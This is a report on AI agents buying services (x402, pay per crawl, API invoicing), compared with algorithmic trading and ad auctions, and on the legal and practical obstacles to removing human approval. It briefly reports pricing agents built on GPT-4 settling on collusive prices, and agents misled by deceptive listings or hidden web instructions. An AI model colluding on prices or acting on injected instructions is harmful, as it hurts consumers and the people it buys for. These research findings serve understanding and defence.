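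Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer of Raptive, which sells advertising for websites, told Digiday that charging per crawl would mostly make AI companies crawl less. Conroy's figure supports this. If half of a crawler's visits are to unchanged pages, an operator that knew which pages had changed could halve its bill without missing anything. Cloudflare is developing a signal to identify changed pages.

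Blocking crawlers should increase sales more than any improvement in the payment system, because a crawler's operator has little reason to pay for pages it can get for free. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare was due to start blocking crawlers that collect training data from pages with advertising, unless the page's owner chooses to allow them (The Next Web, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline*, 2026).

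### Licences that people negotiate

Publishers and AI companies had also signed more than 50 licensing contracts by June 2026, according to *Cloudflare、「Monetization Gateway」を発表 x402でAIエージェント課金を拡張* (久遠, 2026). Such a licence can cover a whole archive for years and specify whether the buyer may train on it, quote it or both, whereas a pay-per-crawl charge buys one copy of one page.

Fifty contracts is far fewer than the 1,400 sites earning money through TollBit, but a single contract could easily be worth more than all of those sites' TollBit income. Brookings describes these one-to-one deals as opaque, so the totals cannot be compared. It considers the newer marketplaces better for publishers in some ways because they offer more control and better data on what bots take. It also warns that most of the startups running them depend on venture capital and could end up controlled by the technology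 companies they are supposed to protect publishers from.

Pay per crawl and negotiated contracts mostly suit different sellers. Cloudflare argued that small sites need pay per crawl because they lack the contacts and bargaining power to get a contract. Large publishers have both, and Cloudflare lets them admit a particular crawler for free if they have a separate deal with its operator. As a result, the most valuable customers may never use pay per crawl. People decide all the important terms of those separate deals, and the software only collects the pages.

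### What agents buy by the call

Agents use x402 to buy much more than web pages. According to FintecDaily, Chainalysis found that the largest category was model use, followed by data and search. An agent might pay about two cents for an answer from a language model and eight cents for a piece of code. American wallets made 88.1% of the payments for model use and Chinese wallets only 0.1%, which Chainalysis attributes partly to the free models available in China. Chinese wallets made about 90% of the payments for automated checks of blockchain programs, but most of the payments went to one service, AgentLISA, so this category is hardly a market yet.

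Levine's other examples of sellers include Firecrawl, which fetches web pages for one cent per query, Browserbase, which rents out browser sessions, and Freepik, which generates images. A service called StableEnrich combines contact data from several providers, and sales teams' agents pay it a few cents per request for leads. Levine bought the data for his article this way, for $0.47 in total.

All this would be possible with a card and an account, but Cloudflare says that agents often give up and hand the job back to a person when they have to register for an API, add a payment method and create a key. x402 removes this setup, but a company that makes a million calls a month gains little because it has to register only once.

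### The same calls on a monthly invoice

Businesses bought API calls and computing power by the unit for years before x402 existed. A person opens an account and accepts the terms, the seller issues a key, and software uses the key as often as it needs to. The seller bills the company at the end of the month.

This invoiced trade is far larger than trade through x402. *Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026), a study for the financial data company PitchBook, puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at nearly $80 billion a year. After subtracting consumer revenue and adding other model providers, databases, search and security services, it estimates that spending on the software that agents run on could reach $80 billion to $100 billion in 2026. That probably overstates what agents buy, because an employee's question to a company chatbot also generates a paid model call. But if agents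 accounted for only a tenth of the lower figure, they would still use $8 billion of services a year, more than 400 times the value of the x402 payments that pass Artemis's filter, which come to about $18 million a year.

Use of AI models seems to be growing faster than x402 payments. Google's models processed 480 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion a year later, nearly seven times as many, though these totals include people's use as well as agents'. The filtered value of x402 payments was flat in the first half of 2026.

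A hypothetical task shows what an agent might spend money on. A sales team asks an agent to find ten possible customers and draft a message to each. The agent calls a language model 50 times, each time sending its notes so far, which average 20,000 tokens, and getting 800 tokens back. It also runs some web searches and looks up three phone numbers from a seller that the team's company has no account with.

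| Purchase | Quantity and price | Cost | How the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | 1 million tokens at $3 per million | $3.00 | Monthly invoice |
| Text the model writes | 40,000 tokens at $15 per million | $0.60 | Monthly invoice |
| Web searches | 20 at 1 cent | $0.20 | Monthly invoice |
| Phone numbers | 3 at 3 cents | $0.09 | x402 |

The task costs $3.89, and 2.3% of that goes through x402. If the company ran it 10,000 times a month, the blockchain would show 30,000 payments worth $900, which would make the company look like a fairly busy buyer. The other $38,000 would appear only in private accounts. Shorter tasks cost far less, and Yang puts a simple one at a few cents in total. The split would be similar, though, as long as the company paid for the model under a contract.

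When API calls are invoiced, the agent still spends from a standing budget and buys from an automated service, as it does with x402. Counting only payments made through agent payment protocols therefore badly underestimates the purchases that software already makes without a person's approval.

The buyer may not know what it is paying for either. Cloudflare describes companies in which every engineer uses the same key and nobody in finance can explain the bill. The charges might come from a new project, an intern who used an expensive model to sort email, or a faulty program that used 50 million tokens in a weekend. Auditors can learn as little from an ordinary invoice for a shared key as from the digital currencies in Critch's story.

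### A toll or a trade between agents?

In pay per crawl, the site's owner sets a fixed price for access, and the crawler's operator sets the maximum the crawler can pay. The crawler either pays the price or doesn't get the page. Because people set these terms before the programs interact, the sale is not an agent-to-agent transaction.

Model calls are tolls too. The model writes the answer, but the company that runs it sets the price and decides who may buy. Even when the charge varies with the computing power used, as in the Monetization Gateway's image example, it follows a formula that someone wrote in advance.

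Cloudflare's 2025 announcement raised the idea of going further, with prices that depend on demand and on how many users the buyer has, and agents that negotiate for access with a budget. Yang describes agents that hire specialist agents and pay them for each finished task, but presents these as concepts and says many such dealings do not exist yet. If they did, one sign would be software quoting two buyers different prices for the same page without following a fixed rule.

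Paid access still matters to Critch's scenario, because a production web would need data and computing power, and software can already buy both without a person's approval. But most of the money leaves the automated part of the economy, because publishers pay writers, and AI companies pay for staff, chips and electricity. Metered access could grow a hundredfold without making the automated economy more self-contained, unless the sellers started buying what they need from other automated firms.

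## Share trading and online advertising as older machine-run markets

Programs already trade with each other in the stock market and in online advertising, on a far larger scale than agent payments. Both markets have had decades to develop in the direction Critch describes, so their history is a useful guide to what large volumes of machine trade lead to.

### How a program buys shares

Suppose a pension fund decides to buy 100,000 shares of a company. A single large order would push the price up, so the fund's broker uses an execution algorithm. The program tracks prices and volumes and sends many small orders over the day, perhaps aiming for 5% of what others trade. A person has chosen the share and the total amount, but the program chooses the time and size of each order and often the exchange.

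A market-making algorithm might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.02, earning two cents whenever it does both. It constantly changes its offers as prices move and its holdings grow or shrink. People limit how much it may hold but don't choose the individual trades.

The exchange keeps unfilled orders in a list called an order book. Say the book contains two offers to sell, 300 shares at $10.02 and 500 at $10.03, and an order arrives to buy 600 shares for at most $10.03. The exchange's computer matches the cheapest offer first, so the buyer gets 300 shares at $10.02 and 300 at $10.03, for $6,015 in total. The other 200 shares stay in the book. If two offers have the same price, most exchanges fill the older one first, so a firm that reacts a thousandth of a second sooner gets the trade. Trading firms therefore pay to put their servers in the exchange's building, a practice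 called colocation.

A share trade in which algorithms place both orders belongs in the same cell of the grid as an ad bid, because the software on each side decides within a standing budget. The exchange only applies the matching rules.

### How much of the trading is automatic

Trading moved to algorithms quickly. In 2003, algorithms handled less than 20% of equity market volume, according to the investment bank Jefferies (2023). By 2022, they accounted for about 60% to 73% of share trading in the US, 40% to 50% of share trading in Europe and more than 70% of futures trading, according to estimates quoted in The TRADE's *Beyond the Data*.

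Official figures are lower because regulators usually count only high-speed traders, who are just one group of algorithm users. Japan requires these firms to register, and 55 had done so by the end of June 2025. The Financial Services Agency (2025) reported that they made between 32% and 37% of each month's trades by value in Tokyo-listed shares from January 2024 to June 2025. The measured share depends heavily on how high-speed trading is defined. CMS's *ESMA* (2014) summarises a study in which the EU's markets regulator put the high-speed share of European trading in May 2013 at 24% by one method and 43% by another.

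The newest exchange figures come from India, where orders from colocated servers (those housed at the exchange) reached a record 43.4% of share turnover on the National Stock Exchange (NSE) in April and May 2026, according to TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* puts all algorithmic trading, including from computers elsewhere, at over half of the exchange's volume.

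These percentages don't give the share of trades with software on both sides. If algorithms do 40% to 50% of both the buying and the selling in Europe, and buyers and sellers are matched at random, algorithms are on both sides of 16% to 25% of trades. European exchanges handled €64.7 billion of shares a day in April 2026, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026). On these assumptions, algorithms would have traded €10 billion to €16 billion of shares a day with each other. That is at least €20 million a minute during trading hours. Ling and colleagues' upper bound for independent x402 trade on Base is about the same amount over ten months.

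On India's NSE, 2.6% of active investors accounted for 92.3% of share turnover in May 2026. A few wallets also dominate x402, but the NSE figure shows that a real market can be extremely concentrated.

### One ad auction, from page load to winning bid

When someone opens a web page with a space for an ad, an auction for the space usually goes like this:

1. The browser asks the publisher's ad software to fill the space.
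2. The software sends a bid request to one or more ad exchanges. The request describes the page, the size of the space, the device and often the reader's rough location and interests. It also includes a minimum price and a deadline, typically around a tenth of a second.
3. The exchanges forward the request to bidding programs, each of which works for many advertisers.
4. Each program estimates what the space is worth to its advertisers and replies with a bid, or doesn't reply.
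5. The exchange picks the highest bid above the minimum and the browser loads the winner's ad.

The estimate in step 4 is a multiplication:

value of showing the ad = chance that it leads to a sale × profit from the sale

If a shoe shop makes $20 on a sale and the program estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance that showing an ad will lead to one, the ad is worth 0.4 cents. Advertisers quote prices per thousand ads, so the equivalent bid is $4. Most exchanges now use first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, so the program bids less than $4 to leave the shop a profit. If it bids $3 and the next-highest bid is $2.50, the shop pays 0.3 cents for this one ad. To avoid overpaying, programs estimate the lowest bid that will win. They also lower their bids when a campaign is using up its daily budget too quickly.

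The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group that objects to how much personal data ad auctions spread, estimated in 2022 that the auctions broadcast information about people in the US and Europe 491 billion times a day. The estimate covers bid requests rather than ads sold, and excludes Facebook and Amazon. At that rate, the auctions sent out as many requests in half a minute as Ling and colleagues counted x402 payments in ten months. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, the industry's trade body, put US revenue from automated ad sales at about $135 billion in 2024, including some sales at prices people had agreed beforehand.

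### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they dropped several per cent further within minutes and then mostly recovered. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the futures regulator (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released that September.

They traced the crash to a large sale of E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 pm in New York, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined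 holdings.

All that trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% rule means selling 900 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000, the program has to sell 4,500, although no new buyer has appeared. Whoever chose the rule had used volume as a measure of demand, and it is just as easy to make that mistake with x402 payment counts.

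Prices then fell too fast for anyone to intervene. Terrence Duffy, executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the E-Mini market, told the US Senate that in the last moments of the fall, the contract dropped 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second on sales of just 1,100 contracts (Duffy, 2010). The gap between the best offers to buy and sell, normally a quarter of a point, briefly widened to 6.5 points. CME's software then paused the market for five seconds.

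When trading resumed, buyers returned and the futures price began to recover. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers the chance to return, and urges regulators to require similar pauses in the share markets. CME had an interest in praising its own system, but the timing supports its account. The share markets, which had no common pause, were disrupted for longer. Some firms had withdrawn their real offers, leaving only placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at, and a few shares sold for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

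The cause is still disputed. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said these orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing fake orders.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The 2010 crash resulted from many programs that each did roughly what their owners intended. In 2012, a single faulty program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

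Knight's order router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. The router still contained old code, unused since 2003, that had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code.

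On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. It kept sending child orders for them without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own. Closing these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

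Knight's staff had several chances to stop the faulty trading. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits and ran late when volumes were high. Knight had no procedure for shutting the router down, so its technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old code too.

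Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had never connected one to the router. It also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk had used test data by mistake. Knight fixed that problem but didn't check its other systems. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

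Knight's $2 million limit was not enforced, like the iPhone buyer's $500 budget in Stanford HAI's example, and Knight's positions reached more than 3,000 times the limit.

### Pauses, limits and kill switches

After these failures, regulators and exchanges added more automatic limits on trading. US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They used the 7% halt four times in March 2020. Separate limits pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far too quickly.

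CME Group pauses trading in a futures contract when its price moves too fast. According to the exchange's *Velocity Logic*, it also stops matching orders for the related options until a few seconds after the futures resume. Customers can add, change or cancel orders in the meantime, so a new price can form before trading resumes.

Brokers also have to check orders before they reach the market and reject, for example, any that are too large, too far from the market price or likely duplicates. A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. In the EU, such checks are meant to stop erroneous orders and system faults that could disrupt the market (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026). The checks are still uneven, and ESMA, the EU regulator, issued the briefing partly because national supervisors had applied the rules on them differently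 (ESMA, 2026).

Automatic trading halts work because people decide in advance when trading should stop and software carries out the decision. Software triggered CME's pause in 2010 without anyone acting in the half-second before it. Halts also require an exchange that every order passes through, which x402 lacks. Circle can freeze an account's USDC, but that is a slow way to stop a program that makes 1,500 purchases a second.

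### Fake readers and quiet collusion

A circuit breaker would not help against fraud, the most persistent problem in online advertising, because fraud doesn't look like a crash. Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian, rented more than 2,000 servers and programmed them to act like people browsing the web, moving a mouse, scrolling and stopping videos halfway. Advertisers bid to reach these fake readers on pages that imitated thousands of real publishers' sites, and paid Zhukov's business more than $7 million. A US court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2021.

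This resembles the manufactured payments on x402, except that the money came from advertisers outside the scheme. An advertiser that pays to reach a fake reader loses all of that money, so advertisers have funded years of work on detection. In 2017 the industry introduced ads.txt, a file in which a publisher lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space. It makes imitating a publisher much harder but doesn't prevent fake readers on a site the fraudster owns. If agents ever spend large sums with sellers they don't know, they will likely face similar frauds.

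Software that sets prices can cause harm that is even harder to see. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), with simulated firms whose programs learned prices by trial and error. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers measured the result like this:

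profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means the firms earn what they would under full competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a single monopolist. If a firm would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, a profit of $180 is a gain of 0.8. The programs typically reached gains of 0.7 to 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again. This response made undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels deter their members from doing it.

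The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than they would get in most real markets. But Assad, Clark and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour at German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both appeared to have adopted pricing software, but not if only one had. Language models may not need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pricing agents based on GPT-4 compete in a similar simulation. The agents soon settled on prices well above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went.

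Competition law mostly prohibits agreements, and these programs never made one. In Critch's story, courts have no remedy because consumers are getting cheap goods. Here consumers would be paying too much, but a court could still struggle to find anyone who had broken the law.

### The three markets side by side

| | Share trading | Ad auctions | x402 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | €64.7 billion a day on European exchanges (April 2026) | About $135 billion a year in automated US sales (2024) | About $1.5 million a month after filtering (May 2026) |
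| Who sets the budget | Investors, and risk managers at trading firms | The advertiser, per day or per campaign | Usually the wallet's owner |
| What the software may do | Place, change and cancel orders for listed securities | Bid for ad space | Pay any seller that accepts the token, within the wallet's limits |
| Are prices negotiated? | No, the exchange matches orders | No, each program sends one hidden bid | Rarely, as most sellers post a fixed price |
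| How fast can a person stop it? | Automatic pauses take effect at once; people at Knight took 45 minutes | An advertiser can pause a campaign in minutes, but pays for ads already shown | The owner can block new payments if the wallet allows it, but completed ones are final |

The markets differ most in volume, but the difference in permitted actions matters more for Critch's story. A trading program can't hire a lawyer, order steel or decide to go into another business. An agent with a wallet and a web browser can try far more, although most x402 payments are for data and computing.

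### Large markets that never closed

The history of both markets supports the niche reading. Software has made many of the individual decisions in them for well over a decade, and they handle more money than x402 may ever handle, but they still exist to serve people. Pension funds own shares for their members. Advertisers bid to reach people who might buy their products, and they would stop bidding if people stopped buying.

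These markets don't become more independent as they grow, either. European share trading rose from €17.59 trillion in 2024 to €22.24 trillion in 2025, according to The TRADE's *Europe increasingly becoming a patchwork of auctions and off-exchange trading, finds report*, but trading firms still needed staff, electricity and servers from outside just as much as before.

Share trading also shows how counting goods bought for resale can inflate self-containment. Suppose a group of automated trading firms buys $10 billion of shares in a day, $6 billion of it from each other, and spends $2 million on staff, data and power from outside the group. Counting every purchase gives a self-containment of 60%. But the firms bought the shares to resell, often within seconds, and counting only what they use gives zero. Researchers who apply the measure to agents should therefore leave out anything an agent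 buys to resell, such as tokens.

Two markets are a small sample for a base rate, though, and people kept both of them narrow. Shares and ad space are standard goods sold under fixed rules, and neither can be used to make more trading software or factories. Critch's automated firms, by contrast, trade in the things they need to expand. The record of share trading is good evidence that volume alone doesn't lead to closure, but much weaker evidence about a market where software could buy steel, robots and better software.

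The same history also gives the early-step reading some support. Within about twenty years, most US share trading went from people to algorithms, and competition drove the change much as Critch would expect. A trader who approved every order by hand would get worse prices than a rival's program, and an advertiser who wanted to approve each bid could not take part at all. *On the way out?* (Mampatta, 2026) reports that trading through a dealer in India fell from more than 60% of the NSE's share turnover in the 2015 financial year to about 25% in 2026. Part of that fall comes from ordinary investors moving to phone apps, where they still decide for themselves, so the figures overstate the move to algorithms. But there are few signs that anyone went back to slower methods after an accident. After the 2010 crash and after Knight, regulators made automatic trading safer but did not require people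 to approve trades again.

People gave up the individual decisions but kept the power to set budgets, change the rules and close the market. For Critch to be right about agents, people would have to lose that power too. The history of trading suggests that giving up the individual decisions doesn't automatically lead to that loss, at least while exchanges and regulators have the authority to intervene. It also suggests that many fixes come after an expensive failure, which isn't very reassuring if a failure could be permanent.

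### Where language-model agents come in

Language models respond far too slowly to compete for trades made in thousandths of a second or to bid in most ad auctions. They are more likely to do the work of the people who instruct the faster programs used for those tasks. In trading, that means reading news and company reports, deciding what to buy and choosing the settings of an execution algorithm. In advertising, it means planning a campaign and dividing up its budget.

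Advertising companies are already building systems for AI agents to trade with each other. In October 2025, a group including Yahoo, PubMatic and Scope3 launched the Ad Context Protocol, which lets an advertiser's agent describe a campaign in ordinary language to a publisher's agent, ask what space is available and place an order. Sales teams used to settle such orders by email and phone. If both companies let their agents agree the terms, the deal is a much clearer case of agent-to-agent trade than an auction bid, because the agents can discuss what is for sale as well as its price.

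There is less public evidence on trading, although firms already use AI widely in algorithmic trading, which is why ESMA's briefing covers it. In an experiment in the autumn of 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures, and four of them lost money. A few weeks of trading by six accounts is weak evidence of the models' skill, and newer models have since replaced all six. The experiment does show that people can let a language model decide what to buy, when to sell and how much to risk, decisions that a pension fund's execution algorithm never makes.

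Existing safeguards would still catch some mistakes. An exchange can reject an oversized order whether a language model or a simple script sent it. Other risks are new to these markets. A false news story or a hidden instruction on a web page could mislead an agent that reads it, and the agent's orders might all be within the exchange's limits. In 2010, firms had written their trading programs separately, but many firms might now rely on the same few models, so that their agents interpret a story the same way and sell at the same time.

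In advertising, agents could also change who the ads are for. Ad auctions today sell a person's attention. If people use agents to shop, sellers will want to influence those agents, and one piece of software could end up paying to influence another. The shopper would still pay for the product but might never see the offers the agent didn't choose.

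## What keeps a person in the purchase

Agents bought very little from each other in 2026, and whether that is likely to change depends on the reason. The trade could grow quickly if companies are about to remove the obstacles, but it is more likely to stay a niche if the obstacles last. Several of these obstacles also keep a person involved in each purchase, so removing them would bring agents a step closer to Critch's story.

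### Who pays for a mistake

An agent might buy a $900 non-refundable flight to the wrong city. Visa names four parties who could be held responsible for a mistake like this: the person who delegated the task, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model, and the merchant. Lawmakers wrote the existing rules for human buyers, so it isn't clear which of them should pay.

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, limit consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers. But if a customer gives a card or password to another person, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, applies this exception to AI agents too, even if the agent does something the customer never intended. Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw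 (2026), warned that banks could bear the risk, because Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for payment disputes, the regulation doesn't specify whether an agent counts as a person with authority to move money.

Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, updated in November 2026, makes customers solely responsible for the instructions of any outside AI agent they use. Citi treats those instructions as authorised even if they conflict with what the customer told the agent, and it accepts no duty to investigate. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that customers also bear the loss if someone hacks the agent. JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens had already made similar changes, and Wells Fargo's took effect on 24 November.

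The new terms may not be enforceable, because the Act doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under it. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that in December, California was examining whether the banks were shifting losses to customers unfairly.

As long as customers bear the losses, careful ones have good reason to approve every purchase themselves. But this is already starting to change for card payments. American Express is extending its purchase protection to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. Card companies have long used their fees to cover fraud, and they could cover agents' errors the same way if the errors become rare enough.

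Disputes are harder to resolve in long chains of purchases, because card dispute rules are written for a single order. If a research agent pays $5 for a market report, the seller's agent may have bought data from ten other agents, one of which supplied wrong figures. The buyer might get the $5 back, but the seller would then have to recover a few cents from an account whose owner it can't identify. Visa sees no settled way to reverse such payments.

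People can write off a few cents, but not a mistaken $50,000 order of steel. Regulation E wouldn't apply to that order, because it protects only consumers. Companies would have to agree in advance who pays for an agent's error. They have experience with this, since firms that exchange automatic orders through electronic data interchange (EDI) have long signed contracts about how to handle faulty ones. For trade between companies, liability therefore looks like a temporary obstacle.

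### Banks that keep agents out

Some banks went further than changing their terms. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported in October that Citi did not let outside agents log in or make transactions. JPMorgan planned to block them until it had built tools to protect customers. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account, which is the clearest demand for human sign-off from a large institution.

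These bans are hard to enforce. Banks have found agents they never vetted inside customers' accounts, often because customers had shared their passwords (CBS News, *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). An agent with the customer's password can look just like the customer. Even when a bank recognises the agent, it may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bankers discussed this problem in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). AP2's signed mandates could provide a record of what the shopper authorised, so the technical side of this obstacle should weaken as banks and shops adopt them.

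The banks' commercial motive for blocking agents may last longer. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays 3% or more. Paying 3% on all those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings, according to an estimate Albu cites. The banks might therefore keep agents away from savings even after they can identify the agents. That would restrict purchases less, because an agent can pay by card through a wallet such as Link without logging in to a bank, and x402 doesn't involve a bank login.

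### An agent can't own what it buys

The law treats an agent as a tool. An agent can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, so the deals it makes belong to the person or company that uses it.

That rule will probably last, but it barely slows trade. Laws in nearly every US state have long allowed two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. China's E-Commerce Law makes a contract concluded by an automated system binding on whoever uses the system. Sellers are also responsible for what their software does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a refund, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

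Singapore's courts have dealt with a sale between two programs. In 2017, after a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program owned by the firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the contracts were valid, and that whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake depended on what its programmer knew. This test works for a program with fixed rules but is much harder to apply to a language model, because its developers can't foresee most of the deals it will make.

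Software's lack of legal standing is also a weak defence against a production web, because the web is made up of companies, which can already own factories and sign contracts. Software that runs a company controls the company's property without owning it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone in the US could set up a company, put software in charge through its operating agreement and then leave. Courts might not accept this arrangement, but most of Critch's firms don't need it, because they keep their human owners until late in the story.

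### Flaws in the payment software

Two studies in 2026 found flaws in x402 that could leave a seller unpaid or a buyer charged without receiving anything. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) audited three software kits and four live services and found 11 vulnerabilities. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling and colleagues traced some flaws to the x402 specification itself, so even software that follows it correctly has them. Others came from particular software kits or sellers' settings. Both teams reported the problems privately and proposed fixes.

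Some services charge for the text a model writes, although the model may first do a lot of hidden reasoning. Ling and colleagues also proved that no price based only on the visible answer can both be fair to honest buyers and fully protect the seller from dishonest ones. They propose a defence that reduces the losses, with an overhead of 2.8%.

Sellers charging a cent per call can tolerate an occasional loss, so these flaws probably explain little of the low volume so far. Companies would want the flaws fixed before sending $50,000 through the same software, and most look fixable. Stopping people from manipulating the agents themselves will be harder, because an agent that shops has to read text written by strangers. A coalition of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could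 increase risk of scams*).

### Finding a seller worth paying

An agent that can pay any seller still has to decide which ones to trust. Coinbase's directory listed over 13,000 x402 sellers, according to Li and colleagues, but two other trackers counted only 1,853 and 767 in mid-May 2026. Most listed sellers on Base have earned very little, so an agent rarely has a track record to check.

Listings can also mislead agents. In tests by Li and colleagues, a single seller with a misleading listing won up to 71.8% of the agents' choices.

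The usual remedy, a list of approved sellers, protects the buyer, but a new seller can't make a first sale until a person adds it to a list. This makes it harder for agents to find and hire each other, the kind of trade missing from the payment records. Ratings that are expensive to fake, like the system Circle's researchers are trying to build, could help. But anyone can create another seller at almost no cost, so trust may take much longer to develop than the payment technology did.

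### The cost of saying yes

Network fees are no longer much of an obstacle to tiny payments, because facilitators usually cover them and sellers can settle in batches. According to CryptoSlate, MPP similarly offers a session that needs only two blockchain transactions, however many payments the agent makes in between.

The person's time is now the larger cost. CryptoSlate assumes that confirming a payment takes 5 to 15 seconds, which is worth 3 to 10 cents at $25 an hour, so approving a one-cent purchase would cost several times the purchase itself. Yet a tool that Coinbase's Base blockchain released for agents in May 2026 had users approve every payment. On a $50,000 order, an hour of a manager's time at $100 would add only 0.2%. Saving money is therefore a strong reason to stop approving tiny purchases, but hardly a reason to stop approving large ones.

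CryptoSlate suggests that x402 might stay at 1 to 3 million payments a month if people still have to approve each payment, and could reach 10 to 30 million if they approve budgets instead. That may overstate the effect of budgets, because many x402 wallets already pay within preset limits and still buy little. Even 30 million payments at May's average of 52 cents would total less than $16 million a month.

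### Shoppers who want to choose

Shoppers' distrust of agents may fade as the agents improve, but people who enjoy shopping may still want to do it themselves. Landymore notes that some people like shopping so much that they browse simulated shops where they can't buy anything.

This obstacle could last indefinitely, but it affects only part of the economy. Hardly anyone enjoys choosing a supplier of cardboard boxes or weather data. AI companies also have a reason to make buying easier. Meta's Muse is free to use, and Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover its costs with fees from the purchases Muse makes. Meta would therefore lose a fee each time a user abandoned a purchase at the approval step.

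### What regulators had done by December 2026

US regulators had issued few rules specifically for agent payments. Chargeflow found no guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation E. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reported that lawmakers discussed such agents in early September. Albu says regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and officials thought the law might need clarifying. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect court cases. A speaker quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* expects new rules to follow "a new set of accidents", which is roughly how limits on share trading came about.

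The EU AI Act's strictest rules for particular uses don't cover shopping agents and won't take effect until December 2027, according to Chargeflow, though its duties to disclose AI already apply. The EU's older payment law matters more, because since 2019 it has required banks to confirm most online payments with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. Banks may skip the check on payments of up to €30, but must check again after either €100 in total or five payments in a row, depending on which limit the bank uses. An agent buying data at one cent a time could make 10,000 purchases before reaching the €100 limit, but would reach the five-payment limit within seconds.

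Customers can also name a trusted seller once, and the bank may then skip the check for that seller. EU law already has small versions of a spending cap and an approved list. An x402 wallet whose owner holds the key has no bank to carry out the check.

### One approval for 8,000 purchases

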